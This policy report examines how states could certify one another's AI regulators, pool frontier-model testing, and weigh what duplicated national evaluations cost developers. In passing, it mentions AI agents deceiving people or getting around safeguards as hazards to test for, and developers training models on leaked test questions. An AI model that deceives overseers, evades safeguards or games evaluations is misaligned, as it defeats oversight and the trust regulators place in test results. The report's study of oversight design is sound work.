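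| Body | What it audits | How often | What a failing state can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | The state's oversight of its airlines, airports and aircraft | Continuous monitoring, with audits when needed | Its airlines' access to the US and other large markets |
| IMO | The state's application of IMO rules | About every seven years | Its ships' access to foreign ports, or time and money when ports detain them |
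| FATF | The state's laws and how well its authorities apply them | About every six years in the current round | Easy dealings with foreign banks |

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states' aviation oversight and publishes how far each state complies, but it cannot ground an airline. Penalties come from other bodies, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assesses foreign oversight systems itself and can bar a failing state's airlines from the US. Because the FAA judges the state, a careful airline can suffer for its regulator's faults. A careful AI developer in a badly regulated state would have the same problem under a similar scheme.

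FATF has the warning stage that the IAIO proposal lacks. A state on its "grey list" has committed to fix specific weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF, 2026). FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa from the list after they completed their plans (FATF, 2025), and removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026 after on-site visits (FATF, 2026). States on FATF's more serious list face harsher consequences. For example, FATF has told all countries to apply extra checks to transactions linked to Myanmar, according to Hello Banker's *FATF issues updated list of high risk and monitored jurisdictions October 2025* (2025).

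Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that these systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But better aircraft would have prevented many accidents without ICAO, and the FATF figure measures compliance, not how much money criminals launder. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that FATF's effectiveness is hard to assess.

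### Belfield's version: no certificate, no advanced chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining certification with control of computer chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency (the IAEA), would set safeguards for national frontier regimes and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, member states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certified regime. This follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

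Belfield's agency would go further than the IAIO by monitoring companies and data centres as well as states, and it might eventually inspect them. Belfield describes the difference as a spectrum, since the IAIO could also monitor companies if their governments asked.

Chips are easier to stop at a border than software. Anyone can copy a model file, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in very large data centres. The main suppliers are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to agree to restrict exports. Stockpiling would not help a state cut off from these exports for long, because new chips quickly outperform old ones. The restriction would also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

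Exporters would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. They would then add random audits to catch smuggling, and later build security features into the chips. They would make exports depend on certification only after taking these steps.

Belfield expected smuggling, resentment from chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and more tension with China. But Belfield argued that US export controls already caused all three problems, while certification would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. This argument relies on the controls as they stood in 2024 and assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if they did not.

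*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Secure Chips Agreement as an example of a treaty with its own inspectors. It cautions that a national regulator and an international inspectorate need substantially different things from hardware controls, so a chip feature designed for one may not suit the other.

### A model from state A on sale in state B

Suppose a developer in state A wants to sell a new model in state B, and both states hold certificates. State A might use the procedure in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for national approval of frontier models based on how the FAA approves aircraft types. A's regulator authorises the training run after checking the security plans and the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator and developer agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer then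 runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results and sets conditions for release.

From the certificate, B knows that A's rules meet the common floor and that auditors found A's regulator capable of enforcing them. It knows nothing about this particular model. B could reasonably still ask for:

- a summary of the evaluation, including the exact version tested
- tests of the product as sold in B, with its tools and in B's languages
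- proof that the product complies with B's own laws, for example on privacy
- reports of any serious incidents since release

B could even repeat A's hacking test, because the certificate lifts the import ban but the IAIO proposal does not oblige B to accept A's results. Trager and colleagues point out that many countries treat ICAO standards as a baseline and add their own requirements. The developer therefore avoids a second test only if B chooses to accept A's results or the IAIO forbids repeat testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission already forbids jurisdictions to duplicate tests under its schemes. Without such a rule, certification would make reciprocal acceptance easier to justify but would not require it.

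Suppose auditors find that A's regulator has been approving models without reading the test results, and A loses its certificate. B's law then bars products that contain A's AI. A model from A may still be safe, since its developer might have tested it well. B can cut off an online service, but it cannot recall copies of a downloadable model. A manufacturer in state C that used A's model to design its pumps might also lose the right to sell them in B.

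The proposal does not settle what should happen to models already in use. B could keep them on sale for a few months while an evaluator it trusts repeats the most important tests, and immediately withdraw any model that looks dangerous. This might also be easier to defend under trade law than a ban. A WTO panel would ask, among other things, whether B had a reasonable alternative that restricted trade less. Trager and colleagues think bans that follow international standards would probably be upheld, but A could argue that B should have tested the models instead.

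The penalty is also harder to use against a state that is home to more of the important AI developers. If A were the United States, withdrawing the certificate would cost B access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, so most governments would probably find a reason to leave it in place.

### Secrets and paper regimes

Certifying states is attractive mainly because no international body needs a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. National regulators deal with their own companies and act as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". This matters because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A certificate would also give other states some reason to rely on tests they may be unable to run themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research suggesting that when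 tests require high levels of access and security clearance, AI institutes may be able to run them only on models from their own countries.

The firewall is incomplete. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO might need to lower its threshold, but explaining why could alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest using the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as showing secrets to only a few staff. A state could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though other states would then be less likely to adopt it.

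The same firewall makes it harder to tell a working regime from one that exists only on paper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that bodies like FATF and ICAO monitor whether states adopt good rules, but only in some cases check whether they enforce them. FATF says its new round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more emphasis on what countries achieve. Trager and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested that the IAIO also assess outcomes, as FATF does with its 11 "immediate outcomes".

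It is less clear which outcomes an AI auditor would measure. A year without a disaster proves little, and a regulator that refuses no models may be lax or may oversee careful developers. In Qiao and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of countries, a state needs regulatory action as well as rules to get the top grade for its oversight of AI agents. For cooperation across borders, they look at sources such as court judgments, administrative decisions and signed agreements. Public records like these can show that a regulator acted, but not whether it understood the tests. To find that out, auditors would have to read a sample of the regulator's files on individual models, which contain the secrets that the firewall protects.

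Even a diligent regulator may rely on weak tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They propose a treaty under which AI institutes would audit each model, with access to its inner workings, and states would have to pause development if an institute found the risk unacceptable. These audits would give other states better evidence about each model, but developers and their governments would have to reveal much more.

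### States that can refuse and states that cannot

A major AI power could refuse an audit. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an organisation also called the IAIO, expected states to be reluctant to hand over decisions but concluded that a body with binding powers would work better. Trager and colleagues ask less of states, since their IAIO would not need a treaty and would leave enforcement to national governments. They would also consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, while still giving other states a say.

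These concessions might win over a government that worries about secrecy or influence, but they would do less to persuade one that rejects outside review altogether, as the US might, given its opposition to new AI institutions. Losing market access is also a weak threat to a country whose models other countries want. Scholefield and colleagues thought trade could be a powerful incentive if leading AI states such as the US and China took part, and they considered both countries essential to their own proposed treaty.

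Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small club of aligned states. Its members could trust one another with more information and agree faster, but outsiders would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was the more likely outcome.

Smaller states are less able to refuse. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring 13 February 2026* (2026) lists Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Poor or war-torn states often do have weak regulators, and the list has also included richer states such as Kuwait, so this doesn't prove that FATF is biased. But a similar list for AI could cut off countries that train no frontier models. A state with one large data centre would still need a licensing system, and without a certificate it could lose access to foreign models and to the chips to run its own.

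Under the proposal, the IAIO would monitor companies for states that cannot afford to, and help other states build up their own regulators. The proposal cites the Kyrgyz Republic, which resolved a serious safety concern from a 2016 ICAO audit with on-site training from ICAO staff and experts from four countries. Such help would make certification cheaper for a small state but would not give it much say over the standards. Its influence would depend on how many board seats went to countries without a frontier industry.

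## An international body that tests models for many states

A state with a careful, certified regulator may still be unable to test a frontier model because it lacks the staff, the computers and the developer's permission. Several proposals would let states share a tester. The tester could belong to governments or to the industry, or it could be one country's institute working for others.

### How a shared facility would work

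Suppose ten states found a testing facility that costs £100 million a year and split the bill in proportion to national income (these numbers are invented). For comparison, the British government has backed UK AISI with £360 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A member with 40% of the ten states' combined income would pay £40 million a year. If it left, the other nine would have to raise their payments by two thirds to keep the same budget, so the possibility of its leaving would give it a lot of influence even if every state had one vote. To limit that influence, the founders could cap each state's share or require members to keep paying for a few years after they give notice.

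They would also have to decide whom to admit. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groupings for work on standards: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, a group built around the US and China, and a group open to the whole world. The same groupings would also work for a testing body. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that global guardrails need both the US and China to take part. But the US would presumably be reluctant to send unreleased models to a facility with Chinese staff.

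An international facility would have no legal power of its own to obtain models. It could ask developers for voluntary access, as UK AISI does, or its member states could require developers to submit models before selling them there. Even then, the developer's home government could block access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official defended the White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models from Britain by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The article also reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could deny most of an international facility's staff access to a model, even if the facility were in Washington.

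The facility would then need somewhere safe to run the model. If it kept a copy of the weights on its own isolated computers, its evaluators could work without the developer watching, but the weights of every leading model would be in one place for spies to target. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer could see the secret test questions and might train later models on them. A compromise would be a sealed system where the developer loads the model, the evaluators load the questions, and neither can copy the other's material, though both would have to trust whoever built and ran it.

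Staff would be just as hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research, so a new facility would probably recruit from it and weaken it. Borrowing staff from national institutes for two or three years would do less damage, and they would take home what they learned.

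Member governments could choose which hazards to cover and leave the test tasks to technical staff. If governments set the tasks, one with a large AI industry might press for easy ones. Members would still disagree about priorities, since one might want more tests on biological weapons and another more tests on fraud in Swahili.

The facility could publish a summary of its results, send the full report to every member's regulator and restrict hazardous details to cleared officials. Intelligence agencies would also be interested in a finding about a new way to break into networks, so members would have to agree on who sees it first. If only the richest members received the details, the others would have paid for a report they could not verify.

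Finally, the founding agreement would have to specify what members must do with a result. They could promise to rely on the facility's factual findings, as the 2017 US–EU medicines annex provides, while deciding for themselves whether to allow the model. Without such a promise, a regulator could repeat a test that its government had already helped pay for.

### The 2023 consortium proposal

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a body made up of developers and third-party evaluators. Their list of publicly known third-party evaluators of large-scale risks in September 2023, which they did not claim was complete, had six names, including Apollo Research, RAND and Scale AI. They could name the partners of only two. They identified these problems with the system:

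- Limited diversity: there were few evaluators, and those working with the leading developers seemed to look only at extreme risks. They neglected others, such as harm to economic or political systems.
- Races to the bottom: an evaluator that wants more business has a reason to be lenient.
- Badly allocated effort: several evaluators may test for one danger while nobody tests for another.
- Barriers to sharing knowledge between organisations.
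- No coordinated response when an evaluation reveals a serious risk.
- Scalability: the supply of evaluations may not keep up with the number and complexity of models.

Their remedy was an intermediary. Suppose five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators all deal directly with the members of the other two groups. They need 5 × 6 + 5 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 140 separate relationships. If each deals only with the consortium, they need 21. (These numbers are invented too, and some of the 21 relationships might be very difficult ones.)

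The consortium would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them, accredit evaluators and produce standards. It could also help manage responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to collect comments, do more research and hold workshops before writing a final proposal and looking for money.

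This structure would suit reciprocal acceptance less well than a state-owned body. Regulators would receive the consortium's results, but its core members would be developers and evaluators. A government would have little reason to bind itself to tests whose priorities the tested companies had helped to set. The proposal's method of delegating evaluations could still work in a body run by governments.

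### Hassabis's American standards body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a more detailed proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He wanted the US to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would probably provide most of the money.

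The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that reached the thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the model was open. This definition differs from the EU's presumption, which is based on computing power, and it would exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. Developers of frontier models would voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would write the protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to run tests relevant to national security. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological threats and other serious hazards, possibly including attempts by AI agents to deceive people or get around safeguards.

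Once the procedure had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the US. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Hassabis expected the tests to change often, perhaps every quarter at first. The body would initially consult developers about the tests but would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Outside auditors could help with the tests and the assessments.

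The timetable's "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could comply with the voluntary stage by handing over a model the day before release. The essay also doesn't specify who would decide that the procedure was good enough to become compulsory, a decision that would matter a great deal to Google and its competitors.

The international part of Hassabis's proposal is much vaguer. He calls the American body a starting point for shared standards and hopes it would encourage other countries to reach a consensus, but he offers foreign governments no seats on the board and no right to see reports. A French regulator would not necessarily learn how an American model had done, even though a French developer might have to pass the American test to sell in the US. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI all want the US to set the terms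 for a body with international reach.

Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival companies, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies then began planning a body without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

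Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved, according to Li Jia, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn.

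Li gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and create a qualification for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

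Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the largest companies could write the rules without smaller competitors, making the authority a barrier to entry. The authority is modeled on FINRA but would lack an important feature, government oversight, which the SEC provides for FINRA. Its enforcement powers are undefined.

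As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own arrangements with METR and other evaluators, on different terms. Setting common terms for access and publication would be a useful first job for the authority, if the companies were willing to adopt the stricter ones.

### Tests that developers pay for

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. It compares industry funding to the system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, but those representatives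 may develop conflicts too. The article also warns that the public would distrust a tester that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

States can trust a regulator that takes industry money. Fees from drug companies fund much of the work of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, and many countries rely on both. But the fees are compulsory, and a company that dislikes an FDA decision can't take its American application to a more lenient agency. Companies that set up a voluntary authority could presumably leave it or cut its budget.

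The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for the most sensitive decisions, such as defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, and a separate part of the system would evaluate the models. This would help make testing independent of developers, but it would not help testers get access, which companies currently grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements.

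States could probably accept a developer-funded test if developers had to pay regardless of the result, people outside the industry set the criteria, and regulators could read the full evidence. The planned authority does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Its choice of people could also affect whether states accept its tests. The working group discussed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes has the right expertise, but METR might need a qualification from the authority.

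### What carries over from the IAEA and CERN

States can also pay for an international body themselves, as they do for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both often serve as precedents in discussions of AI, but the two do very different work.

The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for the peaceful purposes they have declared. Its inspectors measure the material, install cameras and seals, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect traces. The agency analyses some samples in its own laboratories near Vienna and sends others to approved laboratories in member states, under codes that hide where they came from. It reports what it finds, and its board can refer a serious breach to the UN Security Council, but national regulators still license reactors.

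An AI body could copy this division between a small central laboratory and a network of national ones. It could also copy the funding arrangement, in which member states pay for inspections, so a reactor operator cannot punish a strict inspector by withholding a fee. Coded samples would be less useful for AI, because experienced evaluators could often guess whose model they were testing.

The IAEA's authority is harder to copy. Most states have accepted inspections of all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which civilian sites to open. If an AI treaty made the same concession to the US and China, it would leave out most of the models that other countries want tested. Measuring the uranium in a container is also easier than testing a model, because a model's results depend on how skilfully the tester prompts it.

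A testing facility could fund its computers and give researchers from small countries access to them by the method CERN uses for its particle accelerators near Geneva. No CERN member would want to pay for the accelerators alone. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. Scientists from hundreds of universities design the experiments and analyse the data.

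But CERN owns the machines it uses to study particles and needs no company's permission to use them. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available, while a facility that tests whether models can help with cyberattacks would have to keep many of its results secret. CERN also works on a much longer timescale. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008. Much of that time went into engineering, but an AI facility that took even three years to open would have to test models very different from those it had planned for.

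### Three ways to organise the testing

The proposals and precedents suggest three designs for a body that serves governments.

| | Central laboratory | Hub that assigns tests | National institute that serves others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own international staff | Members' national institutes | One country's staff |
| Likely time to start | Years | Months, if institutes already have access | Weeks |
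| Who needs access to the model | One laboratory | Every institute with a test to run | One institute |
| A small state's influence | A vote on the board | A vote, and perhaps tests to run | Whatever the host offers |
| Main weakness | Host-state pressure and slow decisions | Delay and uneven quality | Dependence on the host government |

If a developer offered a new model 30 days before release, a central laboratory could sign one contract and start immediately. A hub might instead assign hacking tests to Britain, biological tests to the US and multilingual safeguard tests to Singapore. Each institute would run the tests it is best at, but the developer would have to trust all three with the model. Ten days of arguing over assignments would use up a third of the time, so a hub would need to settle most of them a year ahead. Under any of the designs, 30 days would be too short for a review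 as thorough as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic.

A national institute could start soonest, and Britain has offered its own. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the UK was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement doesn't name the countries, set a price or specify whether those countries would receive full reports. The offer could mean anything from training foreign officials to testing models at their request.

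There does seem to be demand. After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work and that the UK would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The government's latest budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement doesn't include a figure for testing alone.

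Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would include checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If other countries helped revise those standards, an international testing hub could later adopt them as its protocols.

For now, a country that accepted the offer would depend on Britain's priorities and Britain's voluntary agreements with developers. The institute might have to choose between an urgent British request and a foreign one, and a developer might object to sharing the results. The UK could make the offer more attractive by publishing terms that let partner regulators help choose the tests, receive the full report at the same time as British ministers, and get early warning if a developer cuts off access. Some countries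 will still want their own testers. For example, Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that a new centre in Eswatini aims partly to reduce African businesses' dependence on external assessments.

### Shared expertise and a single point of failure

The best argument for pooling evaluators in one international body is that skilled evaluators are scarce. Ten states with four good evaluators each may be unable to run a difficult biological test that one team of forty could run. Pooling could also give Kenya and Japan the same evidence at the same time, which one-sided reliance on a British or American institute does not guarantee.

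Equal access to a report is less valuable if the test is secret, even for a government that owns a tenth of the laboratory. The laboratory could let one cleared expert from each member read the tasks and logs on site without taking copies. But if the tests drew on American intelligence, the US might refuse to let some members' experts read them.

The host state could also influence the work by denying visas, ordering staff to keep findings secret or stopping a developer from sending a model. A treaty could give the laboratory and its staff the legal immunities that international organisations usually have. They would then be better protected than CAISI's staff, who work for the US government. But immunities would not make an American company deliver a model against its government's wishes.

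Relying on one tester may be the most serious technical problem. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the institutes caught an error in Singapore's first maths score only because the British and American scores were higher. If Singapore had been the only tester, every member would have received the wrong score. A hub could therefore give its most important tests to two institutes. CERN similarly has two large detectors with separate teams, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012.

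A hub with a small permanent staff therefore looks like the most practical way to begin. The institutes already exist, and their joint exercises have given them some practice at dividing the work. They could start with downloadable models, which they can test without the developer's permission. The hub could test unreleased American models only after the US government agreed to give it access.

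## How much separate national testing costs developers

A testing hub, accreditation, joint trials and certification audits would all cost money. If developers have to help pay, they gain only if separate national tests would cost them more than their share. Companies and their trade associations argue that duplicated rules are expensive, but they have published little evidence of how much repeated tests of frontier models cost.

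### The companies' argument

OpenAI has set out most of the argument. In June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for American federal law. The blueprint would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year, under common standards that allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". OpenAI also wants democracies to develop compatible safety frameworks. In July its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, followed up with *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

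A developer may release several versions of a model in a year. If six governments each test four versions, the developer has to support 24 evaluations instead of four. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs a new evaluation. Each government may also want the results in its own format, a concern Christoph raised about the EU's Model Reports.

Much of the work of supporting each test falls on a few engineers, because only people who know a model well can explain its safeguards or help evaluators with technical faults. The more governments these engineers have to answer, the less time they have to fix the problems that tests find. Lehane warned that a patchwork of laws would divert resources better spent on safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

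Delay could cost developers more than staff time. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models but set a legal deadline for it. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Lehane said speed matters for security because the people who defend critical infrastructure need the newest models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

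Each extra tester also increases the risk that secrets will leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favour of rigorous outside audits, argues that auditors need deep, secure access to information that companies have good reason to keep confidential. Suppose each institute with this information has an independent 1% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure). With six institutes, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. Reciprocal acceptance would reduce that risk only if a report without the secrets were enough for the other five institutes.

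Microsoft has been more positive about working with two governments. In May 2026 it announced agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and did not complain about cost or duplication. The agreements cover partly different work. With CAISI, Microsoft planned to develop better ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. With UK AISI, it planned to research high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

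Microsoft added that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only such institutes and the agencies around them have. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, wrote that outside assessors can bring specialised knowledge and may find problems that a company's own staff miss. A second government's test can therefore be useful to the developer, at least if it checks for something new.

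### American states and foreign countries

Most of the complaints are about rules inside the United States. Lehane's "patchwork" refers to state laws, and OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety. In *Comment on OSTP AI Regulatory Reform* (2025), the trade association TechNet warned the White House that overlapping AI-specific rules could fragment compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained the same month of "onerous and duplicative regulations" and asked federal agencies to look for overlaps.

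An acceptance agreement between countries would not solve these problems. A treaty between the United States and the European Union, for example, would not stop Illinois from requiring something that California does not. The state laws also mainly concern disclosure and audits, not tests by the state. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), California's law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies powers to check the companies' claims.

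Some trade associations complain about differences between countries. The CTA (2025), which represents consumer technology companies, asked the US government to encourage new provisions to align international rules on AI. It also opposed laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country, partly because it thinks they increase security risks. The US Chamber's technology centre, C_TEC (2021), complained of a growing patchwork of local, state, federal and international rules, but two years before any government had an AI institute. Both complaints are about regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about frontier tests.

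*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, makes a more direct argument. If countries used the same evaluations, companies would find it cheaper and easier to work across borders, and lower costs would help new companies enter the market. Countries could do this even if they disagreed about whether to make evaluations compulsory. But the post also recommends adapting evaluations to different languages, cultures and uses, and each adaptation would reduce the saving. It doesn't estimate the saving or the cost of adaptation.

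### What the published figures cover

OpenAI and Microsoft give no figures in these documents for the cost of an evaluation, the staff time it takes or the delay it causes. Most of the available figures come from other sources, and few measure what a developer spends on a government's test.

Running a test can be cheap. HELM, a broad set of benchmarks that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost $85 to $10,926 for each model that they paid to use online, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000. Agents use much more computing power per task, but even UK AISI's Zero Energy test cost a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000.

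Hard tests can be expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a cyber test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 40 such flaws, matching the number of tasks in Cybench, would cost $2–4 million to build. Six countries that each built their own would spend $12–24 million in total.

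This is good evidence that duplication can be wasteful, but the evaluators or their governments would normally pay for it, unless they charged developers. The price may also fall, since one frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself.

The most useful source on staff time is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that five people would work full-time for three months to make one general-purpose model comply, and that the developer would pay for a second external evaluation after failing the first. On these cautious assumptions, compliance would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the capital cost of building the model. The analysis used a draft of the AI Act. Its total includes technical documentation and quality management, so the evaluations alone would cost less. METR's staff spent about six person-months assessing Anthropic, but nobody has published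 how many hours Anthropic's employees spent helping.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and up to 17% of development costs. These figures cover compliance with the AI Act in general, so they shouldn't be applied to frontier tests. At 17%, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would need $170 million of compliance work, far more than the cost of five people working for three months. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American think tank AEI, calls estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable".

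The figures for delay come from government rules, not measurements. The June executive order limits government access before release to 30 days, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The access may delay a release by less than 30 days, because a developer may be running its own final tests at the same time.

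On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. But only one government imposed this limit, so it is not evidence of what repeated tests cost developers.

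Some delay also comes from fixing the problems that evaluators find. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says a company might hold back a model until it has fixed every gap a reviewer found, and warns that this could be expensive. The company would have to fix the same gaps even if one state did the review for all the others.

### A simple model

A rough calculation shows which of these costs matter. The model has five quantities, all from the developer's point of view:

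- N: the number of states
- T: the cost of one test
- P: the cost of one state's paperwork when it does its own test
- p: the cost of the local paperwork that remains under reciprocal acceptance
- S: the developer's share of running the acceptance scheme

Separate testing costs N × (T + P). Reciprocal acceptance costs T + N × p + S. Acceptance therefore saves

(N − 1) × T + N × (P − p) − S

It stops saving money when S is larger than the other two terms combined. Here are two invented cases with six states.

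| | Expensive test | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| One test (T) | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Full paperwork (P) | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Remaining paperwork (p) | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the scheme (S) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of separate testing | $3,000,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost with acceptance | $940,000 | $350,000 |
| Result of acceptance | Saves $2,060,000 | Loses $170,000 |

Acceptance would save a developer money as long as its share of the scheme's cost stayed below $2.36 million with the expensive test, or $130,000 with the cheap one. Many current tests may be closer to the cheap case for developers, because a government institute pays its own staff and the developer mainly supplies access and technical help.

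The number of states matters less than one might expect. The two methods cost the same when

N = (T + S) / (T + P − p)

For the expensive test, the break-even point is $700,000 divided by $460,000, or about 1.5 states, so acceptance would save money with just two states, provided they actually accept the result. Each state that insists on its own test and full paperwork adds $460,000. If four of the other five states did so, the developer would still save $220,000, but if all five did, it would lose $240,000.

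The cost model leaves out delay, which could outweigh all the costs it includes. Suppose each state takes 30 days to test an AI model and each day of delay costs the developer $1 million (also an invented figure). If six states test one after another, the release is delayed by 180 days. If they all accepted one state's test, the developer would save 150 days and $150 million.

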